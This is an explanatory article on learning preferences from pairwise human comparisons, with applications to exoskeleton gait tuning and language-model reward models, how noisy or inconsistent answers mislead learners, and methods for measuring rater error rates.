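# Learning from human comparisons when some answers are wrong or inconsistent

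## Learning which option is best from pairwise comparisons

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a family of methods in which a computer program works out what people prefer by showing them two options at a time and asking which is better. The people who answer are called raters, and each question is called a comparison, or query. Engineers use these methods to fit walking devices to the people who wear them, and AI companies use them to train language models on which of two replies people like more.

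Novoseller (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare two options instead of scoring each out of ten: their scores drift over time, while they answer "A or B?" more reliably. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information, and raters have limited patience. Novoseller cites one group of researchers who thought more than 50 queries unacceptable in a real application. The learner therefore often has little information, and some of it will be wrong.

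### The loop

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame that lets people with paralysis walk. Its step length has to suit the person inside, and no instrument measures comfort. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, had three able-bodied volunteers try step lengths from a set of 15, spaced evenly between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each session ran like this:

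1. The program picks a step length, and the user walks with it for long enough to form an opinion.
2. The user says whether this walk was better or worse than the previous one, or reports no preference.
3. The program revises its estimate of how comfortable each of the 15 step lengths is.
4. It uses the revised estimate to pick the next step length, and the cycle starts again.

Users could also ask for a longer or shorter step, which the program recorded as one more preference. After 20 walks, the researchers took the step lengths that the program rated highest, middling and lowest, and had each user rank the three blind. All three users ranked them as the program had. Guessing would produce that result about once in 216 tries, so the program had learned real preferences, which differed from person to person. The test is coarse, though, and does not show that users preferred the top step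 length to those just above and below it.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic procedure to language models, at a very different scale. It trained a Google model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote candidate responses, and the program selected two of them and received a choice between them. After every batch of 64 prompts, the program updated a reward model (a neural network that scores responses) and used its scores to adjust the language model. The best variant, which takes the reward model's uncertainty into account when picking pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional method trained on 200,000.

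A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, stood in for human raters in making those choices. The program drew each choice at random, using probabilities from a formula of the same form as the one the learner was fitting. The simulated raters therefore made many random mistakes, but all of them fit the learner's assumptions, which may not be true of real raters' mistakes.

### From answers to probabilities

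Behind both cases lies the assumption that every option has a value, a hidden number that is higher the better the option is by the standard the learner should learn. The learner never observes values. It observes answers, and it needs an answer model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the values. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their values:

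$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

If A is better by 1, the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the error rate, the probability that an answer names the worse option, is 27%. At a difference of 3 the error rate falls to about 5%, and at a difference of zero the rater is equally likely to pick either option. Reward models are usually trained as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes, by assuming this formula and adjusting the network until the recorded answers are as probable as possible.

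Tucker and colleagues used the older Gaussian variant, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In this model, the rater's impression of each option is its value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the rater chooses the option with the larger impression. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ[(v_A − v_B)/(√2σ)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve looks much like the logistic one except in the tails, where the Gaussian model makes a wrong answer about a very unequal pair close to impossible. In *ROIAL*, a later exoskeleton study, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) switched to the logistic curve because its heavier tails worked better in practice.

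An answer changes the learner's probabilities through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in odds form:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{answer} \mid H_2)}$$

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that A is better by 1 and H₂ the hypothesis that B is better by 1, and suppose the learner starts at even odds. An answer for A has probability 0.73 under H₁ and 0.27 under H₂, so it multiplies the odds of H₁ by about 2.7 and raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A second answer for A raises it to 88%. An answer for B then divides the odds by 2.7, which returns the probability to 73%. If the error rate is the same ε for every pair, the multiplier is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for a rater who errs one time in ten.

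Multiplying the ratios together like this assumes that the answers are independent given the values. If one rater misreads the question the same way ten times, the formula wrongly counts those answers as ten independent pieces of evidence.

The learner's posterior is its set of probabilities after all the answers so far. In the exoskeleton study, the posterior covers whole curves of comfort against step length. The prior gives similar step lengths similar comfort values, so an answer about 12 centimetres also shifts the estimates for nearby lengths. This is how 20 walks can cover 15 options, but it also means that one wrong answer can distort the estimates for several step lengths. The query policy is the rule that uses the posterior to choose the next comparison. Tucker and colleagues drew one plausible comfort curve from the posterior and tried the most comfortable step length on that curve.

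### What the learner is trying to find

Suppose the exoskeleton's user only wants a comfortable walk. Then a precise estimate of how bad the worst step lengths are has no use, and every walk spent on them is an unpleasant one. Theorists study this situation as the dueling bandit: a learner repeatedly chooses two options to compare, sees which one wins, and tries to lose as little as possible along the way. (A bandit, after the slot machine, is any problem of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.) The loss is called regret. In the definition that Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give as the common one, total regret after T comparisons is

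$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\Delta_{*,i(t)} + \Delta_{*,j(t)}}{2}$$

where i(t) and j(t) are the two options shown at step t, and Δ with the subscripts * and i is the probability that the best option beats option i, minus one half. If the best option would beat the two on show with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, that comparison costs (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. Comparing the best option with itself costs nothing, and teaches nothing either. A learner that keeps regret low has to stop exploring at some point and commit, so a wrong answer just before it commits may do more harm than the same answer early on.

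The alternative is to count every comparison equally and measure how many the learner needs to identify the best option with, say, 95% confidence. This suits a laboratory that pays raters per answer, where showing someone a poor response does little harm.

Both of these accounts are about finding the best option. Li and colleagues wanted to estimate the value of every option, or at least every tolerable one, because they hoped to learn why people prefer some gaits to others. They point out that the two goals call for different questions. The earlier program concentrated its trials around the peak, so it estimated the rest of the comfort curve imprecisely. Li and colleagues spread their trials across four gait parameters, avoiding only the region that users found unsafe or uncomfortable, and accepted less precise estimates near the top. The needs of a reward model for a language model fall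 between these two goals. It has to score whatever the language model writes next, but if the language model is improving, most of those responses will be fairly good, so accuracy about terrible ones matters less.

### Kinds of bad answer

A rater who presses the wrong button has made a random error and would probably give the right answer if asked again. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such errors but assumes they happen mostly on close pairs, whereas pressing the wrong button is equally likely on any pair. When two options' scores differ by 10, the model puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip on an obvious pair can outweigh many correct answers.

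When two options are nearly tied, even careful raters give wrong answers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that options become harder to tell apart as their winning probability approaches one half, and that at exactly one half no finite number of comparisons is enough. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a pair that splits 51 to 49 takes about a hundred times as many comparisons as one that splits 60 to 40. This is less of a problem for a learner looking for the best option, since mistaking one of two near-equals for the other loses almost nothing. For a full ranking, however, near-ties can use up the available comparisons. Tucker and colleagues let users answer "no preference", so that they didn't have to invent a difference.

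Systematic errors recur whenever someone asks the same or a similar question. Stanford's *Inversion*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, traces many of them to context, because people's behaviour reflects their fatigue, time pressure and fluency as well as their judgement. For example, a professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word paper reviews, while an overworked postdoc writes 400-word ones at midnight. A program that treats length as a sign of expertise will misjudge the postdoc on every review, and collecting more reviews will not correct the error. A similar problem could affect the exoskeleton, because the user compares each walk with the one before it and, as they tire, might keep rating the later walk lower. Varying the order of the options would cancel much of this bias. If the program always tries long steps after short ones, the bias would look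 like a dislike of long steps.

Most dueling-bandit theory assumes that each pair has a fixed winning probability, so it doesn't cover raters who lie strategically. The closest formal model lets an adversary reset the probabilities before every comparison, the most general setting that *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes. A rater who is truthful on most pairs but lies about the few that decide the outcome is more dangerous than one who always lies, because a learner that knows a rater always lies can reverse the answers.

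Then there are people who each answer consistently and disagree. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) reports on six able-bodied users. Most had preferences that fitted a measure of dynamic stability, roughly balance kept up through motion, while one user's fitted measures of static stability instead. Nobody had made a mistake. Pooling can even create contradictions that no individual holds, as in an example from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, with three equal groups choosing pizza toppings:

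| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Hawaiian |
| 2 | Mushroom | Hawaiian | Pepperoni |
| 3 | Hawaiian | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

Majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, two thirds of a group might prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two thirds mushroom to Hawaiian, and two thirds Hawaiian to pepperoni. There is then no Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other option), so the regret formula above, which requires a best option, doesn't apply. A learning algorithm that models these answers as noisy reports from one person will treat the cycle as error.

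This kind of disagreement counts as error only if someone has first chosen a single standard. For an exoskeleton, the obvious standard is the wearer's comfort. For a language model with millions of users, someone has to decide whose judgement counts, and until they do, "wrong answer" has no definite meaning for the pairs on which people differ. Whatever the standard, how often real raters err has to be measured.

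### Not knowing, and not being able to know

A learner may predict a 50% chance of either answer for two different reasons. It may be confident that the options are equally good, in which case the rater will choose at random and the answer will teach it nothing. Or it may be confident that one option is much better but not know which. Reducible uncertainty, which the literature calls epistemic, is uncertainty that more answers could clear up. Answer noise, which the literature calls aleatoric, is the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew every option's value.

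Li and colleagues chose their trials by a quantity that separates the two, the expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{values})\right]$$

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The subtracted term is how unpredictable the answer would still be, on average, if the values were known. For the pair of equal options, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If instead the rater would pick A either 95% or 5% of the time, and the learner assigns equal probability to these two rates, the gain is 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. People also tend to find questions with a high gain easy to answer.

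*AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to send to a reliable source of answers during language-model training, uses the distinction to filter pairs. It discards those with a predicted winning probability between 0.29 and 0.71 as too ambiguous to be useful, then picks from the rest a response on which its ensemble of predictors disagrees most. If the filter uses the ensemble's average prediction, it also discards a pair when half the predictors give one option a 95% chance of winning and half give it 5%, because the average is 50%. Yet that pair would be the most useful one to ask about. Under Bradley–Terry, the filter also discards every pair whose values differ by less than about 0.9, and a search for the single best option may well come down to such pairs.

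Noise in the answers does not by itself seem to prevent learning. When Li and colleagues made their simulated users noisier, the program learned more slowly. But those users' errors came from the kind of answer model the program assumed, in which the better option always wins more than half the time. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, the learner could reach the wrong conclusion if A is truly better but a shared misreading leads raters to name B in 60 answers out of 100. The surplus of 20 answers multiplies the learner's odds in favour of B by 2.7 twenty times, to nearly 500 million to one. The central question about wrong answers is therefore whether they only delay the right choice or lead the learner to choose the wrong option.

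## How one wrong answer leads the learner to a worse option, and how it gets back

An example with three options, A, B and C, is small enough to work through by hand. A is the best, but the learner doesn't know this and starts by giving each option a 1/3 probability of being the best. It does know that the rater picks the best option with probability 0.8 in any comparison that includes it, and is equally likely to pick either of the other two when comparing them. This answer model is cruder than Bradley–Terry because it doesn't assign each option a value, and only separates one best option from two equally good others.

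The learner first asks about A and B, and the rater wrongly names B, which happens one time in five. That answer had probability 0.2 if A is best, 0.8 if B is best and 0.5 if C is best. The three hypotheses started out equally likely, so dividing each number by their sum, 1.5, gives new probabilities of 0.133 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.333 for C. The learner is right to favor B on the evidence so far, and whether the error lasts depends on what it asks next.

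Suppose it repeats the question, the rater now answers correctly, and A then beats C as well:

| Answers so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B beats A (wrong) | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| Then A beats B | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.439 |
| Then A beats C | 0.496 | 0.310 | 0.194 |

The first answer divided the odds of A against B by four and the second multiplied them by four, so the two cancel exactly. C now leads with probability 0.439, because it has not been compared with anything, while A and B have each lost once and the best option seldom loses. The probability that A and B win once each is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if either of them is best, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if neither is. A learner that treated this lead as a finding would settle on C without having asked about it. The obvious next step is to ask about A and C, where one right answer puts A in front. A third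 question about A and B would be less useful, since another right answer leaves A barely ahead of C, by 0.449 to 0.439.

A learner that keeps asking recovers quickly from a single random error. Right answers about A and B are four times as common as wrong ones, so it takes 1.7 more answers on average to bring the two options level again.

### Four learners after the same answer

The simplest learner deletes whichever option loses. Once the wrong answer has eliminated A, the learner compares B with C and picks one effectively at random. The learner's chance of ending at A depends on the order of the comparisons, which has nothing to do with how good A is. If A is in the first comparison, it has to win twice in a row, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If B and C are compared first, A has to win only once, and the probability is 0.8.

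Deleting learners are in practical use, with language models as the raters. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) have a language model write eight solutions to a problem and pick one by a knockout. Several model judges vote on each match, each assessing one aspect, such as logical soundness. The knockout is attractive because it needs only seven matches. Guan and Du accept that a strong solution can be eliminated early by a difficult opponent, but report that this is rarely a concern in practice. That may well hold for their tasks, where more than one of the eight solutions may be correct and losing a correct one does little harm.

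Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, work out how much protection a knockout needs. In their version the model makes each comparison K times, and the majority winner goes through. Let N be the number of candidates, g the probability that any one of them is correct, and p > 0.5 the lowest probability that a comparison between a correct and an incorrect solution comes out right. Then

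$$P(\text{wrong result}) \le (1-g)^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil \, e^{-2K(p-0.5)^2}$$

The first term covers the case where no candidate is correct, and the second covers the case where a correct one is eliminated. With one correct solution among eight and p = 0.8, the second term falls below 5% at K = 23 repeats. This bound is conservative, since an exact binomial calculation gives 11. When many candidates are correct, the knockout can work without repeats. If 30% of them are correct and each comparison is right 80% of the time, a knockout among eight returns a correct solution 72% of the time, and one among 32 does so 92% of the time. The three-option example has only one A, so no other copy remains once it is eliminated.

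All of this assumes that errors in repeated comparisons are independent. For cases where they aren't, Chen and colleagues propose a league, which scores each candidate by its average win rate against several random opponents. A loss lowers the average without removing the candidate. A correct solution can lose to one particular rival every time and still come top, as long as its average stays above that of every incorrect solution. An incorrect solution that the judge wrongly prefers to most opponents would still win the league.

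The second learner deletes nothing but stops as soon as its most probable option passes 0.5. The wrong answer raises B's probability to 0.533, so the learner stops and chooses B. When the first question compares A and B, the learner chooses A 80% of the time, but when it compares B and C, the winner also reaches 0.533 and the learner always stops at a worse option. Over all three possible first pairs, it is right 53% of the time, which matches its confidence when it stops. Its probabilities are accurate, but the threshold is too low for a reliable choice. Waiting for 0.95 would reduce its errors to 5% or less if the answer model is correct, but would take more questions.

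The third learner always compares the two options it currently considers most likely to be best. After the wrong answer these are B and C, so it leaves A out. If B wins, B's probability of being best rises to 0.762 while A and C tie at 0.119, and the learner picks one of them at random to compare with B next. If C wins, C has 0.606, B has 0.242 and A has 0.152, and the learner compares B and C again. Relative to A, each answer multiplies the winner's probability by 1.6 and the loser's by 0.4, so one win each multiplies both by 0.64. The longer B and C stay level, the less likely it is that either is the best, and A returns to the top two after at most five comparisons of B with C, whatever the rater answers.

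The fourth learner uses Thompson sampling, the exoskeleton program's method of acting on a random draw from the posterior. It draws each of the two options to compare according to the current probabilities of being best, and redraws both if they are the same. A has only a 0.133 probability of being best, but it appears in the next pair with probability 0.39. (Keeping the first draw and redrawing only the second gives 0.35.) If A is not in that pair, its chance of appearing in the following one rises to 0.54 or 0.47, depending on which option wins. A has about a 0.70 chance of appearing within two comparisons.

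After the same wrong answer, one learner thus needs a few extra questions, while another loses the best option. A wrong answer does lasting harm when the query policy stops producing evidence that could correct it. Deleting A or stopping at B cuts off that evidence. Comparing B with C can still provide it, at least if the learner treats an even score between them as evidence for A.

### Lock-in without deletion

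Without that understanding, a learner can stop showing the best option without ever deleting it. Suppose a learner keeps only a tally, gives every option a first try, and then always pairs the two with the highest share of wins. A, the best option, has lost its only comparison, to B, so its share is zero. If C now beats B, both B and C have at least one win, so their shares will always be above zero and A will never appear again. If A and B are the first pair, the probability of these two answers in this order is 10%.

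*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes when this kind of trap exists for a greedy learner, which always takes the option it currently rates highest and never explores on purpose. The learner in the paper receives numerical scores, but the same mechanism applies to comparisons. Say a user's comfort averages 0.8 at a step length of 15 centimetres and 0.6 at 12, but the first walk at 15 happens to score only 0.3. The greedy learner switches to 12 centimetres and stays there, because walks at 12 keep scoring around 0.6. Its estimate for 12 is accurate, but more walks at 12 can't correct its estimate for 15.

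Slivkins and colleagues use the term decoy for a possible set of average scores that can trap the learner. The best option under a decoy is not the truly best one, but the decoy gives that option its true average score. In the example, the decoy is the hypothesis that 12 centimetres scores 0.6 and everything else scores less. If the learner's assumptions rule out every decoy, the problem is self-identifiable, which means that knowing the average score of any inferior option is enough to see that it is inferior. This would be true if the learner knew in advance that the user's favourite step length scores 0.8, since 0.6 could not be the favourite's score. In the three-option case, knowing that the best option wins 80% of its comparisons also rules out decoys.

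They prove that the growth of a greedy learner's regret depends on whether there is a decoy, at least when the number of possible score functions is finite. Without a decoy, the learner's total regret grows only with the logarithm of time. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with a single sample of each option, there is a positive probability that it chooses the decoy's option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. In some cases the proof guarantees only a very small probability, so it does not show that greedy learners usually fail, but it does show that more time does not guarantee recovery. Decoys exist in almost every instance of several standard families of problems, including those in which scores are a linear function of an option's features.

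A milder form of the same problem affects learners that merely ask less often about options that look bad. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the hot stove effect, in which people who have had one bad experience with something avoid it and so never find out that the experience was unrepresentative. In his example, an option has a true average payoff of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and just one more if it is negative. Ten more samples shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one more sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Although each learner simply averages the payoffs it saw, the mean of the final averages over many learners is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

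Careful Bayesian updating removes the bias on average across learners, but Denrell shows that when payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, most Bayesian learners still end with estimates below the prior mean. In the three-option example, the wrong answer made B look too good and A look too bad. Under Thompson sampling, B appears in the next pair with probability 0.85, against 0.39 for A, so the learner will probably test its overestimate of B before its underestimate of A. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but that helps little in a session of 20 or 30 comparisons.

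### One answer, many estimates

So far the wrong answer has made only one option look worse. In the exoskeleton program of Tucker and colleagues, it makes a whole range of step lengths look worse, because the program shares information between similar ones. The program treats the comfort values as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as the step lengths get further apart (a Gaussian process). The length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation falls, was 0.03. If that is in metres, like the step lengths, the comfort values of neighbouring step lengths have a correlation of about 0.97, and those of step lengths 3 centimetres apart still have a correlation of 0.61.

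A user who most likes steps of about 15 centimetres might report, in the first answer, that a 15-centimetre walk was worse than a 10-centimetre one. Under this prior, that answer lowers the estimate for the eight step lengths closer to 15 than to 10 and raises it for the other seven, although the user has tried only two of the 15. The estimate at 16 centimetres falls slightly more than the one at 15, because 16 is further from the gait the user preferred. If the program then kept to short steps, it would neglect about half the range because of one answer.

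But a correction spreads in the same way. If the user later prefers a 16-centimetre walk to a 10-centimetre one, the estimate at 15 recovers too, so the program only has to try a similar gait, not the exact one it misjudged. The random draws of Thompson sampling give it some chance of doing so. Users could also guide it back by asking for longer or shorter steps, since each request counted in favour of a step length 10% or 20% of the range away.

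Sharing information between options makes it harder to see where an error came from. In the three-option case, a low estimate for A can be traced to a comparison that A lost. With a Gaussian process or a neural network, an option may have a poor estimate even if no one has judged it.

### Cutting away hypotheses in batches

A learner that shares information in this way can also delete too much. It deletes hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how good every option is. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) describes the strict version, in which the learner always asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then discards all those that disagree with the answer. If every question halves the set, ten questions are enough to pick one hypothesis out of 1,000. But the true hypothesis survives only if all ten answers are right, and if each answer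 is wrong with probability 0.2, the chance of that is 11%.

Nowak's alternative keeps every hypothesis and gives it a weight. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that agree with it by 1 − β and the others by β, where β is an assumed error rate between 0 and 0.5. A wrong answer reduces the true hypothesis's weight but not to zero, so later answers can restore it. Under some conditions on the questions, the probability of ending at a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of answers if β is larger than the true error rate.

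A method between these two still deletes hypotheses but leaves a margin for error. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to simulated robots. Each hypothesis is one setting of a neural network that scores robot motions. The rater compares two short stretches of motion, and the answer counts against every network that scores them the other way round. Answers arrive in batches of ten. In the strict form, the program keeps only the networks that agree with all ten answers, then repeats the cut on those networks with the next batch.

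The true scoring function survives as long as every answer is right, but a single wrong answer removes it permanently, because later batches can only shrink the set. The choice of questions makes the damage worse. The program works with a sample of 16 networks and asks only about pairs on which at least five of them disagree with the rest, so that each answer rules out many networks. A wrong answer therefore removes a large share of the sample and keeps the networks that are mistaken about that pair.

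The tolerant form replaces unanimity with a vote. A network θ gets one vote for each answer in the batch that it agrees with. The program keeps it if

$$V(\theta) \ge \lfloor (1-\gamma) N \rfloor$$

where V(θ) is the number of votes, N is the batch size and γ is the largest share of wrong answers that the designer wants to allow for. With N = 10 and γ = 0.2, a network needs eight votes. If no batch contains more than two wrong answers, the true function always gets its eight and stays in the set. So do some wrong functions that the strict rule would have removed, which is why Xie and colleagues expect a larger γ to require more questions. Their guarantee for this form is only that the truth remains among the survivors. The limit they prove on the number of questions applies to the case with no errors at all.

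The scores below compare the method with a conventional one that fits three reward networks to the answers under the Bradley–Terry model. Each score measures how well the robot performed by the true scoring function, averaged over five runs, on one of three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, and getting a humanoid to its feet. Higher is better, and the figure after each task is the score of a robot that uses the true scoring function.

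| Task | Method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (148.6) | Conventional | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walking (472.9) | Conventional | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid (210.1) | Conventional | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

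With no errors, the two methods scored about the same on the first two tasks. With 30% wrong answers, batch cutting kept 81% of its error-free score on the cart and pole, while the conventional method kept 30%. The gap was narrower for the humanoid, where neither method came close to the score possible with the true function. Batch cutting did better there with 10% errors than with none, but this is probably chance, given how much the five runs varied. It also beat the conventional method, with and without errors, on three harder tasks, two with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot.

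A further experiment on the walking task isolates the effect of the vote. With 20% of answers wrong, the strict rule (γ = 0) did markedly worse than the tolerant one. Setting γ to 30%, higher than the true error rate, made little difference. In practice a designer has to guess the error rate, and on this task guessing too high was safer than guessing too low.

These conditions favored the method, however. The rater was a computer program that consulted the true scoring function, and Xie and colleagues reversed a random selection of its answers in each batch. In the main comparison they also set γ to the actual error rate. This set-up suggests that no batch contained more wrong answers than the method tolerated. With human raters, the number of mistakes varies from batch to batch. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.2, then 32% of ten-answer batches contain three or more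 errors, and any one of those batches would eliminate the true function under a rule requiring eight votes out of ten. The walking task with errors used 120 batches. At the same error rate, even a rule requiring only five votes out of ten would eliminate the true function in about half of all sessions of that length.

Losing the true function may do little harm, since the remaining hypotheses may differ from it only on close pairs. But the guarantee no longer applies, because the program makes a final decision after every ten answers. Over all 1,200 answers in such a session, the true function would disagree with about 240, and the chance of its disagreeing with more than 300 is well below 1 in 10,000. A rule that counted votes over the whole session could therefore use a margin of 25% with little risk from random errors. However, the program would have to keep many poor hypotheses for much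 longer before it could safely discard them.

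## Measuring how often people's answers are wrong or inconsistent

Xie and colleagues could set the margin in batch cutting to the true error rate because they had added the errors themselves. With human raters, someone has to estimate the rate, usually without an answer key. The usual checks are to repeat a question, plant questions with known answers, ask several people the same question, and look for circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each check misses some kinds of bad answer, so a low error rate on any one of them may not show that the answers are reliable.

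### Asking the same question again

Suppose a rater answers wrongly with probability ε each time, independently. Two answers to the same comparison agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

If each answer is wrong independently with probability ε, two answers to the same comparison agree 82% of the time when ε = 0.1 and 68% when ε = 0.2. Each disagreement contains exactly one wrong answer, so a careful rater's error rate is a little over half the disagreement rate. The exact value is ε = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the agreement rate, and it can be used directly in the learner's answer model.

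*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of this kind. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Error rate from the formula |
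|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 0.29 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 0.15 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 0.20 |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern of more errors on closer pairs. But the sample is so small that, from sampling error alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.31, and a gap this large between slight and strong preferences would appear by chance about one time in six. Switching to "about the same" presumably also counted as a failure to repeat, although it is milder than a reversal. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their model only on the strong ones.

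The formula also assumes the same error rate for every pair. If a rater never errs on half the pairs and errs 40% of the time on the rest, the true average error rate is 20%, but agreement is 76%, so the formula gives 14%.

A more serious problem is that a rater can give the same wrong answer both times. A rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy might choose wrongly every time on 20% of pairs and make random errors at a rate of 10% on the rest. The true error rate would be 28%, but agreement on a retest would be 86%, from which the formula gives an error rate of 8%. The systematic errors raise the agreement, so this rater looks more accurate than one who makes only random errors, at a rate of 10% on all pairs.

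Reversing the order of the options when repeating a comparison exposes a common systematic error, favoring an option because of its position. A rater who always picks the second option will agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found a mild version of this among 94 people who read or heard chatbot replies one after the other. They rated the second reply about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

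The delay between the two sessions is meant to make raters judge afresh instead of remembering their earlier answers, but it may not be enough. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites experiments in which people who wrongly believed they had chosen a photograph of a face favoured that face in later choices. If the same happens with comparisons, a mistaken answer in the first session could become a real preference by the second.

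### Planting comparisons with known answers

Including a comparison with an obvious right answer can reveal errors that a rater would repeat if asked again. Broukhim and colleagues opened each session with a pair in which one reply made sense and the other was plainly nonsense. Of 106 participants, 12 preferred the nonsense, and the researchers excluded them. Someone who answers at random passes such a check half the time, so if those 12 were guessing, about as many other guessers probably passed. With four checks, a guesser would have only a 1 in 16 chance of passing them all.

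Attention checks use easy pairs because their answers are undisputed. Most mistakes happen on pairs that are close in quality, so the error rate on the checks is likely to be lower than on other pairs. A check also catches a rater's bias only if the bias leads to the wrong answer. For example, catching someone who always picks the longer reply requires pairs in which the longer reply is worse. Experts could supply harder pairs with subtle mistakes, but the checks would then depend on the experts being right, and experts often disagree too.

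### Putting one comparison to several people

The retest formula for one person asked twice also works for two people if they judge by the same standard and make errors independently at the same rate. Broukhim and colleagues list agreement rates from earlier work: 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for judging which chatbot reply is more helpful or harmless, and 60% for music. By the formula, the corresponding error rates are 13–16%, 25% and 28%. These estimates are too high if the raters want different things, and too low if they make the same mistakes.

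Broukhim and colleagues also measured how much averaging helps. They estimated the reliability of one person's score for a written reply, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies instead of from the raters or chance, at only 0.24. The reliability of an average over k raters follows from the single-rater figure r:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With nine raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.74. Some of the unreliability is harmless for comparisons, because two people can use different parts of the scale and still agree about which reply is better. A high value means only that another nine people from the same population would produce similar averages, including any bias they share. For instance, longer replies scored higher in this study, and averaging more ratings would not remove that effect.

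The choice of raters may matter too. MultiPref is a public set of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting a tie as a third possible answer. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons on which raters within each group agree tend to be easier.

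However, random error could produce a figure like this even if the two groups did not differ. If four identical raters each erred 18% of the time and were split into two pairs, the pairs would pick opposite winners on about 9% of the comparisons where both were unanimous (ignoring ties). A better test would check whether crowdworkers agree with each other more often than with experts. The two groups' answers also ranked six language models in the same order, so most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. However, Jha shows that a ranking of ten or more models would probably have changed.

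### Looking for cycles

If a rater judges A, B and C on a single scale of value, then preferring A to B, B to C and C to A means at least one answer is wrong. This check never repeats a question, so the rater can't appear consistent by remembering and repeating an earlier answer. If the true order is A, B, C and each answer is independently wrong with probability ε, the three answers form a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε), which is 9% at ε = 0.1 and 16% at ε = 0.2.

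The check is weak because most single mistakes still leave the answers in a consistent order. If the rater wrongly puts B over A but gets the other two pairs right, the answers rank B first. Only a mistake about A and C, the best and the worst, creates a cycle on its own. Under Bradley–Terry, that is the pair people are least likely to get wrong. The check also has to use one person's answers at a time, since pooled answers can form a cycle even when nobody made a mistake, as with the pizza toppings.

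The next table applies all four checks to five imaginary raters. The options appear in random order, which is reversed on the repeat.

| Rater | Agrees with own earlier answer | Planted pairs wrong | Two such raters agree | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random, 10% | 82% | 10% | 82% | 9% |
| Errs at random, 20% | 68% | 20% | 68% | 16% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
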